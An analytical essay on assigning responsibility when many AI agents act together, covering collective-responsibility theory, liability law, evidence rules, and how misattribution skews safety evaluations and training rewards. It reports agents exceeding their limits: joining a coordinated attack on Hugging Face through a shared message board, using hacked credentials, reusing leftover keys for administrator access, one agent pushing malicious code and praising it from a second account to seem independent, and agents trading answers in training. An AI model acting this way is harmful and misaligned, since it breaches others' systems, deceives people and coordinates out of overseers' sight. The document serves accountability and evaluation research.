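Agent A's vote that the database was a test copy meets the second condition, because the majority on that point depended on it. A could also have prevented the deletion by voting "no" on that point, even though it believed the answer was "yes". Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting a reasonable alternative. On their view, the members are responsible and there is no void if they meet the first condition, but it is disputed whether AI agents do.

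Strategic voting suits AI agents less well than human committees, because an operator wants its agents to report honestly and a false vote about the facts would mislead anyone who later read the log. A better solution would be to add a vote on the deletion itself, which would fail by three votes to none. A designer who leaves out that vote is an obvious candidate for responsibility.

### Can a procedure rule out voids?

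Voids can also arise without a vote. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place, guess differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had an option that made a meeting more likely. Bad information can also create a void. If an inventory wrongly lists a live database as a test copy, and every agent has good reason to trust the inventory, perhaps none of the agents is responsible for the deletion, though the person who maintained the inventory might be.

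Braham and van Hees proved that if a decision has at least three possible outcomes and no member can dictate the result, a procedure without voids must sometimes make different members responsible for different features of the outcome. They call this drawback fragmentation.

Suppose a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair chooses Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists and Charlie is an econometrician. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Braham and van Hees would rather accept this fragmentation than voids or a dictator. Engineers can accept it too, since they can repair each agent's contribution separately, but fragmentation makes it harder to compare how much blame each agent deserves.

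Other researchers use a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If three agents vote at the same time and all approve a destructive command that needs two approvals, none of them is responsible under the strict test, but all three can be under Braham and van Hees's test. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses an example of three factories and harm to fish, and concludes that simultaneous choices are probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility.

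Voting in turn helps identify a responsible agent in some cases, but not all. If A approves and B refuses, C alone decides whether the command runs, so C is responsible if it approves. If A and B both approve, the command runs and nobody is responsible by the strict test. C's vote comes too late to matter, and B could not have prevented the harm by refusing, because C could still have approved.

Naumov and Tao proved that when everyone can see the earlier choices, a procedure has no gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which roughly means that the members' choices always end up giving one of them the power to decide. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) studies another approach, which is to ask who could have prevented the gap. When A and B both approve, either could have prevented it by refusing, because the command would then not have run without someone being responsible for it.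 Both are therefore responsible for the gap.

A company can get a similar result by giving one reviewer a final veto, since that reviewer could have stopped any harmful command that ran. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses the term "gap-free" for procedures that always leave someone responsible. But a veto helps little if the reviewer lacks the time or information to use it. In July, one agent announced a risky plan on the message board, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

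### Should the group answer?

If no member is responsible, perhaps the group is. List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that some groups are agents in their own right, distinct from their members. When a group votes on connected questions, its majority decisions sometimes contradict one another. In the deletion example, if the final vote were added, the team would accept all three conditions but refuse to do what they require. To act consistently, a group must sometimes adopt a position that most or even all of its members reject. Its views are then not simply those of its members, and if it is organised to act on them, List and Pettit count it as an agent.

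On one view, a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and has enough control to act on its judgement. Many companies plausibly meet these conditions, and many legal systems already hold companies liable. There is also a practical argument for holding groups responsible, which is that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that nobody had to answer for the harm they did together.

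Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that the formal assumptions behind this case neither describe how groups reach judgements nor state rules that groups ought to follow. If so, the mathematical results are weak evidence that real groups have minds of their own. Other critics point out that members may vote strategically to control the group. If agent C lied about the backup to get the database deleted, blaming the team would hide what C did. An investigator should therefore check whether a member manipulated the group before concluding that only the group is responsible.

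The July message board had some features of a group agent. Agents called it "the collective" and sometimes accepted its decisions. One asked the board for permission to use email credentials from a hacked system to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent, apparently the 38148c that had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But other agents ignored such rulings, anyone could post under any name, and the board had no settled way of making decisions. It also had no money to compensate Hugging Face. A company that operates a team of agents usually has decision procedures, money and control over the agents' permissions, so it is a much better candidate for group responsibility than the team.

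## What does the law do when the responsible agent cannot be identified?

A claimant has to find a company or a person to hold responsible, because AI agents are not legal persons. Nobody can sue an agent, and it has no money to pay damages. Identifying the agent is useful mainly as a step towards finding its developer, its operator or the user who gave it the task.

The claimant does not have to identify the responsible agent if one company ran every agent that could have done the harm. If different companies ran the agents, each company can blame the others.

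### When one company ran every agent

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has led to at least two lawsuits against OpenAI, and neither depends on establishing which run took which file. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed one of them on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and mentions the hundreds of agents mainly to show the scale of the attack. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That argument is about the company's decisions, so it would be the same whichever agents had taken part.

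The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. It wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, surrender profits and pay fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). The number of agents might matter if a court used it to count violations, but even 700 violations would bring only $1.75 million in fines. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

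The complaint also lists 100 unknown defendants as "DOES 1-100". California plaintiffs use such placeholders for people or companies they cannot yet name. Plaintiffs can then sue before the investigation is complete, but they must identify a defendant before collecting anything from it.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST's main claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), is that OpenAI broke a California law against knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. The word "knowingly" makes what individual agents did matter more here. LASST cites evidence that some agents recognised the attack as out of scope. But a court may not treat an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack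 only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, such as the port sweep they traced to the same test in June, could matter more than any agent's transcript.

LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury itself, since it was not the company the agents attacked. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. It is asking for court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

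### Two companies and one deletion

Suppose an online shop uses agents from two outside companies, Arden and Birch. Arden's agent updates the stock list, and Birch's agent answers customers' questions. Both log in to the shop's database with the same account. One of them deletes the customer records, which costs the shop £100,000. The database log records only the account, so it doesn't show which agent deleted them.

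In a civil case, a claimant normally has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the two agents are equally likely to have done it, the probability for each is only 50 per cent, so the shop loses against both companies, although one of their agents certainly deleted the records.

A little more evidence could change the result. If the command's style is 1.5 times as probable from Birch's agent as from Arden's, the probability for Birch rises to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 per cent. On a strict reading of the rule, Birch would owe the whole £100,000, despite a 40 per cent chance that its agent did not issue the command. Courts are often reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone, but the example shows that an all-or-nothing rule is poorly suited to such evidence.

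Courts faced this problem long before AI agents, and in several cases they relaxed the usual rule.

### Making the defendants explain

In 1939, Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in a California hospital. He woke with a pain near his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. He had been unconscious, so he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment could be required to explain what they had done. At the retrial, those who had been present testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the judge found against the defendants.

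The shop is in a similar position to the patient because it could not see what happened inside Arden's and Birch's systems. The companies are better placed to explain what happened than the hospital staff were, since they may have transcripts to consult instead of relying on memory.

However, *Ybarra* involved an injury that seldom happens without carelessness, whereas an agent may delete records because one of the shop's own employees told it to. The doctors and nurses were also treating the same patient together, but Arden and Birch may not know of each other. The shop is also partly to blame for the lack of evidence, because it gave both agents the same password.

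In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which of them had shot him. The California Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that he was not responsible, with both liable for the full damages if neither could. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

The closest match would be a case where both agents carelessly sent a delete command and nobody could tell which arrived first. In the shop's case, only one agent sent a command. The shop could argue that both companies were careless in letting their agents delete records without confirmation. But if Birch's agent had to ask a person before every deletion, Birch is more like a hunter who never loaded his gun. The shop would have to prove that both companies were careless before it could ask either to prove that its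 agent didn't delete the records.

### Paying by market share or by risk

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage, and Sindell later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which of them had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court declined to apply the rule for the two hunters, because the company at fault might not be among the few she had sued. It held that if the companies she sued together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay a portion of her damages equal to its own market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

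A company with 30 per cent of the market may pay some people it never harmed, but over many cases it should pay for about 30 per cent of the harm. This works because the companies made DES to the same formula, so each pill was about equally dangerous. Agents can differ much more. Suppose Arden and Birch have equal market shares, but Arden's agents wrongly delete records once in 10,000 jobs and Birch's do so ten times in 10,000. Arden would pay for half of the losses, although its agents caused only one in eleven. Dividing liability by market share would make more sense if several companies hosted the same open model with the same harness and permissions, and many customers lost data.

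In the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable because it had materially increased the risk.

The shop could similarly argue that both companies increased the risk to its records by giving their agents careless permissions. A court might reply that the workers lacked proof because of the limits of science, while a separate password for each agent would probably have shown which one harmed the shop's records. The Lords also meant their exception to be narrow. And the employers had exposed the workers to the same substance, while two agents may create quite different risks.

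In 2006, the House of Lords decided in *Barker v Corus* that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma a few months later, so a victim could again recover the full damages from any one employer. The main reason for joint liability was that many employers had gone out of business, a problem that could also affect claims against small AI companies.

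### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. LASST relies on the rule in its suit against OpenAI.

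The rule removes a defence but doesn't create a new kind of claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove the other parts of an existing claim, such as negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in its analysis of the bill that everyone in the state was already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while a federation of labour unions supported it.

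Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. In the shop's case, Birch could not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that Arden's agent deleted the records. If the shop can't prove otherwise, AB 316 does not help it. The rule is therefore most useful when the claimant already knows whose agent caused the harm, as in the cases against OpenAI.

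### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further in helping claimants prove their case. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without requiring proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so agents on sale before then generally remain under the older rules. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

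The directive would not help the shop, and Hugging Face could not have used it either. Only people can claim, not companies, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. But suppose a woman lets Arden's and Birch's agents manage her home computer, and one of the agents deletes her family photographs.

She would first have to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. A court could then order each company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If Birch refused, the court would presume that Birch's agent was defective. If the loss was also typical of such a defect, the court could presume that the defect caused it. Birch would then have to rebut these presumptions, perhaps by producing the transcript it had withheld.

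If both companies cooperate and the records are still inconclusive, the court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or link is likely. It is unclear whether a 50 per cent chance for each company would be enough, and national courts may reach different answers.

The directive also provides for joint and several liability, so a claimant can recover the full damages from any one of the liable companies. This applies only after a court has found two or more companies liable for the same damage. It does not make Birch liable merely because its agent might have been the one that acted.

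Two other rules deal more directly with an unknown defendant. If a claimant cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor that sold the product. The distributor becomes liable if it does not name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month. The three-year limit for starting a case does not begin until she knows, or should know, who is responsible. These rules help her trace a known product to a company, but she would still need to know which product deleted the photographs.

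Another weakness is that a court can only order a company to disclose evidence it has. If Birch never kept transcripts, it has none to withhold, so the presumption for refusing to disclose would not apply. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a separate duty to keep logs.

### When will the EU require logs?

The EU's AI Act contains such a duty, but it did not yet apply in December 2026. Articles 12, 19 and 26 require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit count as high-risk. The rules probably would not cover an agent that updates stock lists or answers customers.

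These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the AI Act delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

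The six-month retention period is much longer than the 24 hours for which the assistant OpenClaw keeps its runtime logs. But a claimant has three years to sue under the product liability directive, so a company could lawfully delete a log before anyone asks a court for it. The duty to keep logs concerns events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so a log could satisfy it without showing which of several identical runs sent a particular command.

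### Can an AI's finding serve as evidence?

A claimant who obtains the logs still has to get them admitted in court. American courts have long accepted ordinary computer records, such as a database's list of commands, if someone can show that they are authentic. Showing this does not settle whether a court will admit an AI model's opinion about those records. METR, for instance, used AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts from the July attack.

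When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the expert's methods to be reliable and to suit the facts of the case. This standard could be hard to meet with a writing-style classifier that must always choose among five known models, because a sixth model might have written the text.

The rules are less clear when nobody testifies as an expert. Suppose a Birch employee gives the logs to a chatbot and tells the court that the chatbot's answer was Arden's agent. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". When a team of agents fails, the best tools for finding the one at fault still pick the wrong agent in at least a quarter of cases, so a court could easily give the chatbot's answer too much weight.

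The federal committee that Judge Jesse Furman chairs proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Some commenters thought it came too early, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and prepared a new draft. Under this draft, the party offering an AI's output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably, and would have to notify the other side in advance. A court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances.

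The proposal could not take effect for more than three years even if the committee revives it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

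The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin also sees a gap. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, he observes in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). In the title of his article, he calls for a "hearsay solution". Hearsay rules generally exclude statements by people who are not in court to answer questions. Furman's committee thinks these rules probably do not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

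Ontario is also working on civil rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. A committee expected to have the text ready in November, as Wilbur reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

### When agents hire one another

In a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan, then a law student, considers a harder case than that of the shop, which chose both of its suppliers. One company's agent passes part of a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, and their interaction causes harm. No person chose that combination of agents, and the company that deployed the first one may not know that the others took part.

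Srinivasan argues that existing legal doctrines do not fit this case well. Product liability rules for components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, but here an agent selects them during the job. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions depends on somebody having authorised the work. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable, but they need a record of the exchanges between the agents to judge what each contributed.

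She also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence of autonomy. This seems less of a problem than she suggests, because the rule covers any defendant whose AI allegedly caused the harm. All three would lose the defence if the plaintiff made that allegation against each of them. The plaintiff's main difficulty would be proving that any particular company's agent caused the harm.

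Srinivasan makes three proposals:

- Regulators should require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. It would record which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer.
- Every agent in the chain should have a verifiable identity that leads to its developer.
- Legislators should decide in advance how to allocate liability among the companies. They could make them jointly liable, divide the damages according to fault, or presume that the developer of the agent that organised the work is mainly responsible.

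The first proposal would help with chains of agents but not with the shop's problem. Arden's and Birch's agents shared only a database and never handed work to each other, so there would be no entry to consult. Verifiable identities would help in both cases, if the database recorded them with each command.

The presumption in the third proposal would give a claimant an obvious defendant, who could then seek repayment from the others. But that defendant may be the wrong company. If an operator gave the organising agent permission to hire any agent it found online, the operator's decision may have contributed more to the harm than anything the developer did. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but it would need the operator's records.

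### How shared liability affects care

Liability rules also affect how careful companies are before anything goes wrong. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the economist Bengt Holmström, explains part of the problem using a team whose members each choose how hard to work. Outsiders can see the team's output but not each member's contribution, and the members divide the full value of the output among themselves.

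The best result for the team requires each member to keep working until the cost of a little more effort equals what it adds to the output. But a member who receives only part of the added value will stop earlier. If *s*ᵢ is the amount that member *i* receives from each extra pound of output, the right incentive requires:

*s*ᵢ = 1 for every member

The members can only share out what they produce, so it must also be true that:

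*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1

With two or more members, both conditions cannot hold. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the entire output gives everyone the right incentive.

The same reasoning applies to companies that share the cost of a loss. Suppose Arden's and Birch's agents together cause expected losses of £12,000 a year. Each company can buy a safeguard for £3,000 that would reduce these losses by £5,000, so both should buy one.

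| Who pays for a loss | What Birch saves by buying the safeguard | Does Birch buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company whose agent caused it | £5,000 | Yes |
| Both companies, half each | £2,500 | No |
| Both companies, the full amount each | £5,000 | Yes |

When investigators can identify the agent, each company saves the full £5,000 by buying the safeguard. When they cannot and the companies split the bill, neither buys one. Together the companies save £6,000 on safeguards but cause £10,000 more harm.

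Holmström's solution was to stop requiring the payments to add up to the output, for instance by penalising the whole team when output falls short. In this example, both companies would pay the full amount, so the total would be twice the loss. The companies could pay the extra money to the state as a fine, since a customer that kept it might profit from losing its records. However, a careful company would often pay for harm it had not done.

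Joint and several liability usually works more like the second rule than this third one. The customer can collect the full amount from either company, but only once. If the company that pays can recover half from the other, each expects to bear half of the loss, so neither buys the safeguard.

Another option is to excuse any company that took proper care, as negligence law does. A court may be able to check whether Birch bought the safeguard even if it cannot tell whose agent deleted the records. If Arden has bought a safeguard and Birch has not, Birch alone pays the £7,000 of expected losses that remain. Birch can avoid this by buying the safeguard for £3,000, so it does. The customers then bear the remaining £2,000 of expected losses. The court also has to decide which safeguards were good enough, which is difficult with new technology. Strict liability, under which a company pays even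 if it was careful, avoids that question but depends more on knowing whose agent acted.

The main advantage of joint liability is that it protects the customer when a company cannot pay. Suppose the shop has proved enough for each of the older rules to apply, and that Arden has 60 per cent of the market and Birch 20 per cent:

| Rule | Shop receives if both can pay | Shop receives if Birch is bankrupt |
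|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, as in *Summers* | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Equal shares of the risk, as in *Barker* | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Market shares, as in *Sindell* | £80,000 | £60,000 |

Proportional shares are fairer to Arden, which may have done nothing wrong, but they leave the shop to bear the cost of Birch's bankruptcy. Supporters of joint liability can reply that companies are better able than customers to buy insurance and avoid unreliable partners. That argument would be strong if Arden's agent had hired Birch's, because Arden could have limited which agents its own agent was allowed to hire. It is weaker in this case because the shop brought the two agents together.

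The rules also affect whether companies keep good logs. If Arden and Birch split every unexplained loss equally, a company whose agents cause 80 per cent of the losses pays for only half of them. Better logs would raise its bill, so it has a reason not to keep them. The more careful company would gain from keeping logs, but its logs may not be enough to prove what the other's agents did. A presumption against any company without adequate records would remove the careless company's advantage.

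## How does wrong attribution distort safety evaluations?

A safety evaluation measures one model's behavior, such as how often it attacks systems outside its task. Evaluators therefore can't split responsibility for an act between models, the way companies can split the cost of a loss when they can't tell whose agent caused it. If an evaluator attributes an act to the wrong run, the results may be wrong for two models.

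Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B 50 times each on a shared server. A does something harmful in 10 runs (20 per cent) and B in 2 (4 per cent). If the evaluator mistakenly attributes four of A's acts to B, each model appears to have misbehaved in 6 runs, and the evaluator sees no difference between them. Random mistakes usually narrow the gap between models in this way, which makes the more dangerous one look safer. A consistent mistake, such as believing the names agents give themselves, could reverse the ranking.

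### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges in two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

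The agent submitted the code from one GitHub account and praised it from another. According to a summary of its reasoning that Willison (2026) reproduces, it timed the praise to look like independent feedback. AISI had its own records of the runs, but an outsider could easily have mistaken the one agent for two actors.

Seventeen actions against two makes Mythos 5 look more than eight times as prone to such behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether it was depends on how many runs each model had. Some of these figures follow from AISI's by subtraction:

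| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The two models had similar numbers of runs, so the gap remains when actions are counted per run. If AISI had instead done 100 runs with Mythos 5 and 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 17 actions by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been about 17 per 100 runs for both.

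AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, which left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally likely to misbehave, chance would have produced a split as uneven as 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35 only about 2 per cent of the time. But if five of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed within bounds without this help, the split would be 4 of 43 against 1 of 35, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

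Faulty prompts also complicate the comparison, because they led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. If one model received more of these prompts than another, the prompts would account for part of the difference between the two models. They cannot account for every case of an agent going out of bounds, since some did so with correct instructions.

The total number of test runs can be accurate and still be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the systems of outside organisations, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. That is about 1 run in 23,500, compared with 1 in 12 at AISI. But Anthropic had meant its tests to have no internet connection, and a configuration error left one open in the runs that went wrong. Runs in which an agent had no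 way to reach a real system don't show whether it would have done so, and should be excluded from the total.

The same difficulty affects comparisons in the Hugging Face case. METR's figures imply that, among agents that had found the message board, roughly 60 per cent of those running the internal model joined the attack, compared with roughly 30 per cent of those running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and comparing the two models as a whole would require knowing how many ran each one.

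### What an earlier run leaves behind

Evaluators call it contamination when one run changes the conditions of another. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of OpenAI's package server that anyone could read. OpenAI reports that the later agents used these to regain administrator access to the server and then took control of part of the company's cloud systems.

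This is fairly strong evidence that the later model was willing to use stolen access, because nothing forced it to pick up the keys. It is much weaker evidence that the model could break into the server itself, since earlier agents had already done the hard part. It is unclear whether the later model would have looked for a way in if it had found no keys.

An evaluator could investigate this by running the later model in two copies of the environment, one clean and one containing the leftover files. Suppose the model takes administrator access in 1 of 50 clean runs (2 per cent) and in 30 of 50 runs with the files (60 per cent). A company that gives every agent a fresh machine needs the clean rate, which measures how often the model does this by itself. If a company's agents share a server for weeks, it needs the rate with the files, because earlier agents may have left behind files that make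 access easier.

The incident is also weak evidence about some closely related models. The 19 July model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing, but it had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Attributing its conduct to Astra would mean judging Astra by another model's actions.

Cleaning the server between runs removes only some of the contamination, because deleting files does not change what a model has learned. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the agents' earlier messages, but within two days agents were exchanging messages on it again. The internal model had been in training while an earlier message board was in use, so it may have learned the habit there.

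Contamination also distorts measurements of ability. METR thinks the agents on the board reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An evaluator who credits such a result to a single run will overestimate the model's ability. Testing only isolated runs avoids that error but understates what a group of the model's agents could do.

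### How much are 100 connected runs worth?

When runs influence one another, they provide less information than their number suggests. Pollsters have the same problem when they question several members of one household. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

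Here *n* is the total number of runs and *m* is the number in each shared environment. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results are within an environment. It is 0 if two runs that share an environment are no more alike than two that do not, and 1 if they always end the same way.

Suppose an evaluator carries out 100 runs in ten shared environments of ten, with a correlation of 0.5:

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 100 / 5.5 ≈ 18

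If 20 of the 100 runs misbehave, an evaluator who treats the runs as independent will report a rate of 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 28 per cent. With an effective sample size of 18, the interval is about 2 to 38 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly safe model from a dangerous one.

More runs in the same environments barely increase the effective sample size. With 100 runs in each of the ten environments, the evaluator has 1,000 runs but an effective sample of only about 20. Adding ten new environments of ten runs each would double the original effective sample from 18 to 36.

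The formula assumes that each environment has the same number of runs and the same correlation between them. The correlation can also be negative. If one agent deletes a file and the others then have no reason to, runs in the same environment will tend to differ, and the effective sample size can be larger than the actual number of runs.

In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents shared one message board. If the correlation between their behaviour were 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as two independent runs. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a single environment, but there is good evidence that it was high. According to METR, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Both percentages describe a single group of agents that shared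 information, so neither measures how often the model would attack a company by itself.

### What a count of 44 incidents measures

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models | 21 |
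| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Among the incidents from public documents, Anthropic's outnumber OpenAI's by seven to one. These counts depend on how much each company tests, notices and publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. A company that disclosed no incidents would not appear in this part of the list. METR also chose only the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

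The list is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it. In 25 of the cases the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity within broad tiers. Seven of the incidents come from that model's system card, so some of the finer scores may be biased.

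### Rewarding bystanders in training

Mistakes about who did what can also change how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. If a team of agents receives one high shared score, training also reinforces the actions of agents that did nothing useful. Credit assignment is the task of working out which agents earned the score.

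Suppose three agents repair a program and the team scores 10 points:

| Agent | What it did | Team's score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Wrote the repair | 0 | 10 |
| Tester | Found a mistake in the repair | 6 | 4 |
| Helper | Sent messages that slowed the others down | 11 | −1 |

With a shared score, each agent gets 10, and the helper learns to send more messages. A difference reward, an idea that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, instead gives each agent the figure in the last column:

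difference reward = team's score − team's score without the agent's action

The helper now loses a point. The second term does not depend on what the agent did, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's score.

Like the but-for test, difference rewards fail when contributions are redundant, so two coders who wrote the same repair would both get no credit. Shapley values avoid this but need many more comparisons. Evaluators also have to find out what the team would have scored without each agent, and re-running the task with each one removed in turn takes a lot of compute.

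In 2018 Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, COMA, in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. They trained a second network to predict the team's score for any combination of actions. COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares what an agent did with the average of everything it might have done, weighted by how likely each action was. Suppose the tester had a 50 per cent chance of testing the repair, a 30 per cent chance of skipping the test and a 20 per cent chance of rewriting the code, with predicted scores of 10, 6 and 2. The average, or counterfactual baseline, is:

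0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2

Testing earns 10 − 7.2 = 2.8 and becomes more likely. Skipping the test would have earned 6 − 7.2 = −1.2.

The researchers tried COMA on units in the video game StarCraft, which choose from a short list of moves. A language model's action can be a whole page of text, with too many alternatives to list, so later methods sample a few. In *MALT* (2024), Motwani, Smith and colleagues trained a team in which one model answers a question, a second criticises the answer and a third revises it. They sampled several outputs at each stage and valued each by how often it led to a correct final answer. A criticism that led to the right answer in three of four continuations would be worth 0.75. Other researchers still use shared rewards. In *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Liu, Liang and colleagues compared a team's score with the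 average of several attempts but gave every member the same credit.

Training can reward the wrong agent even when agents are not assigned to work together. OpenAI found that agents with separate tasks had occasionally left notes on shared systems during training, and that other agents had used them. In an example OpenAI made up, an agent posts its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. If another agent copies an answer and is scored as though it had worked it out, training strengthens the copying. OpenAI reports that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one training run, but that more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. It believes that training reinforced this behaviour and probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents in July.

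### Was it the model or the test?

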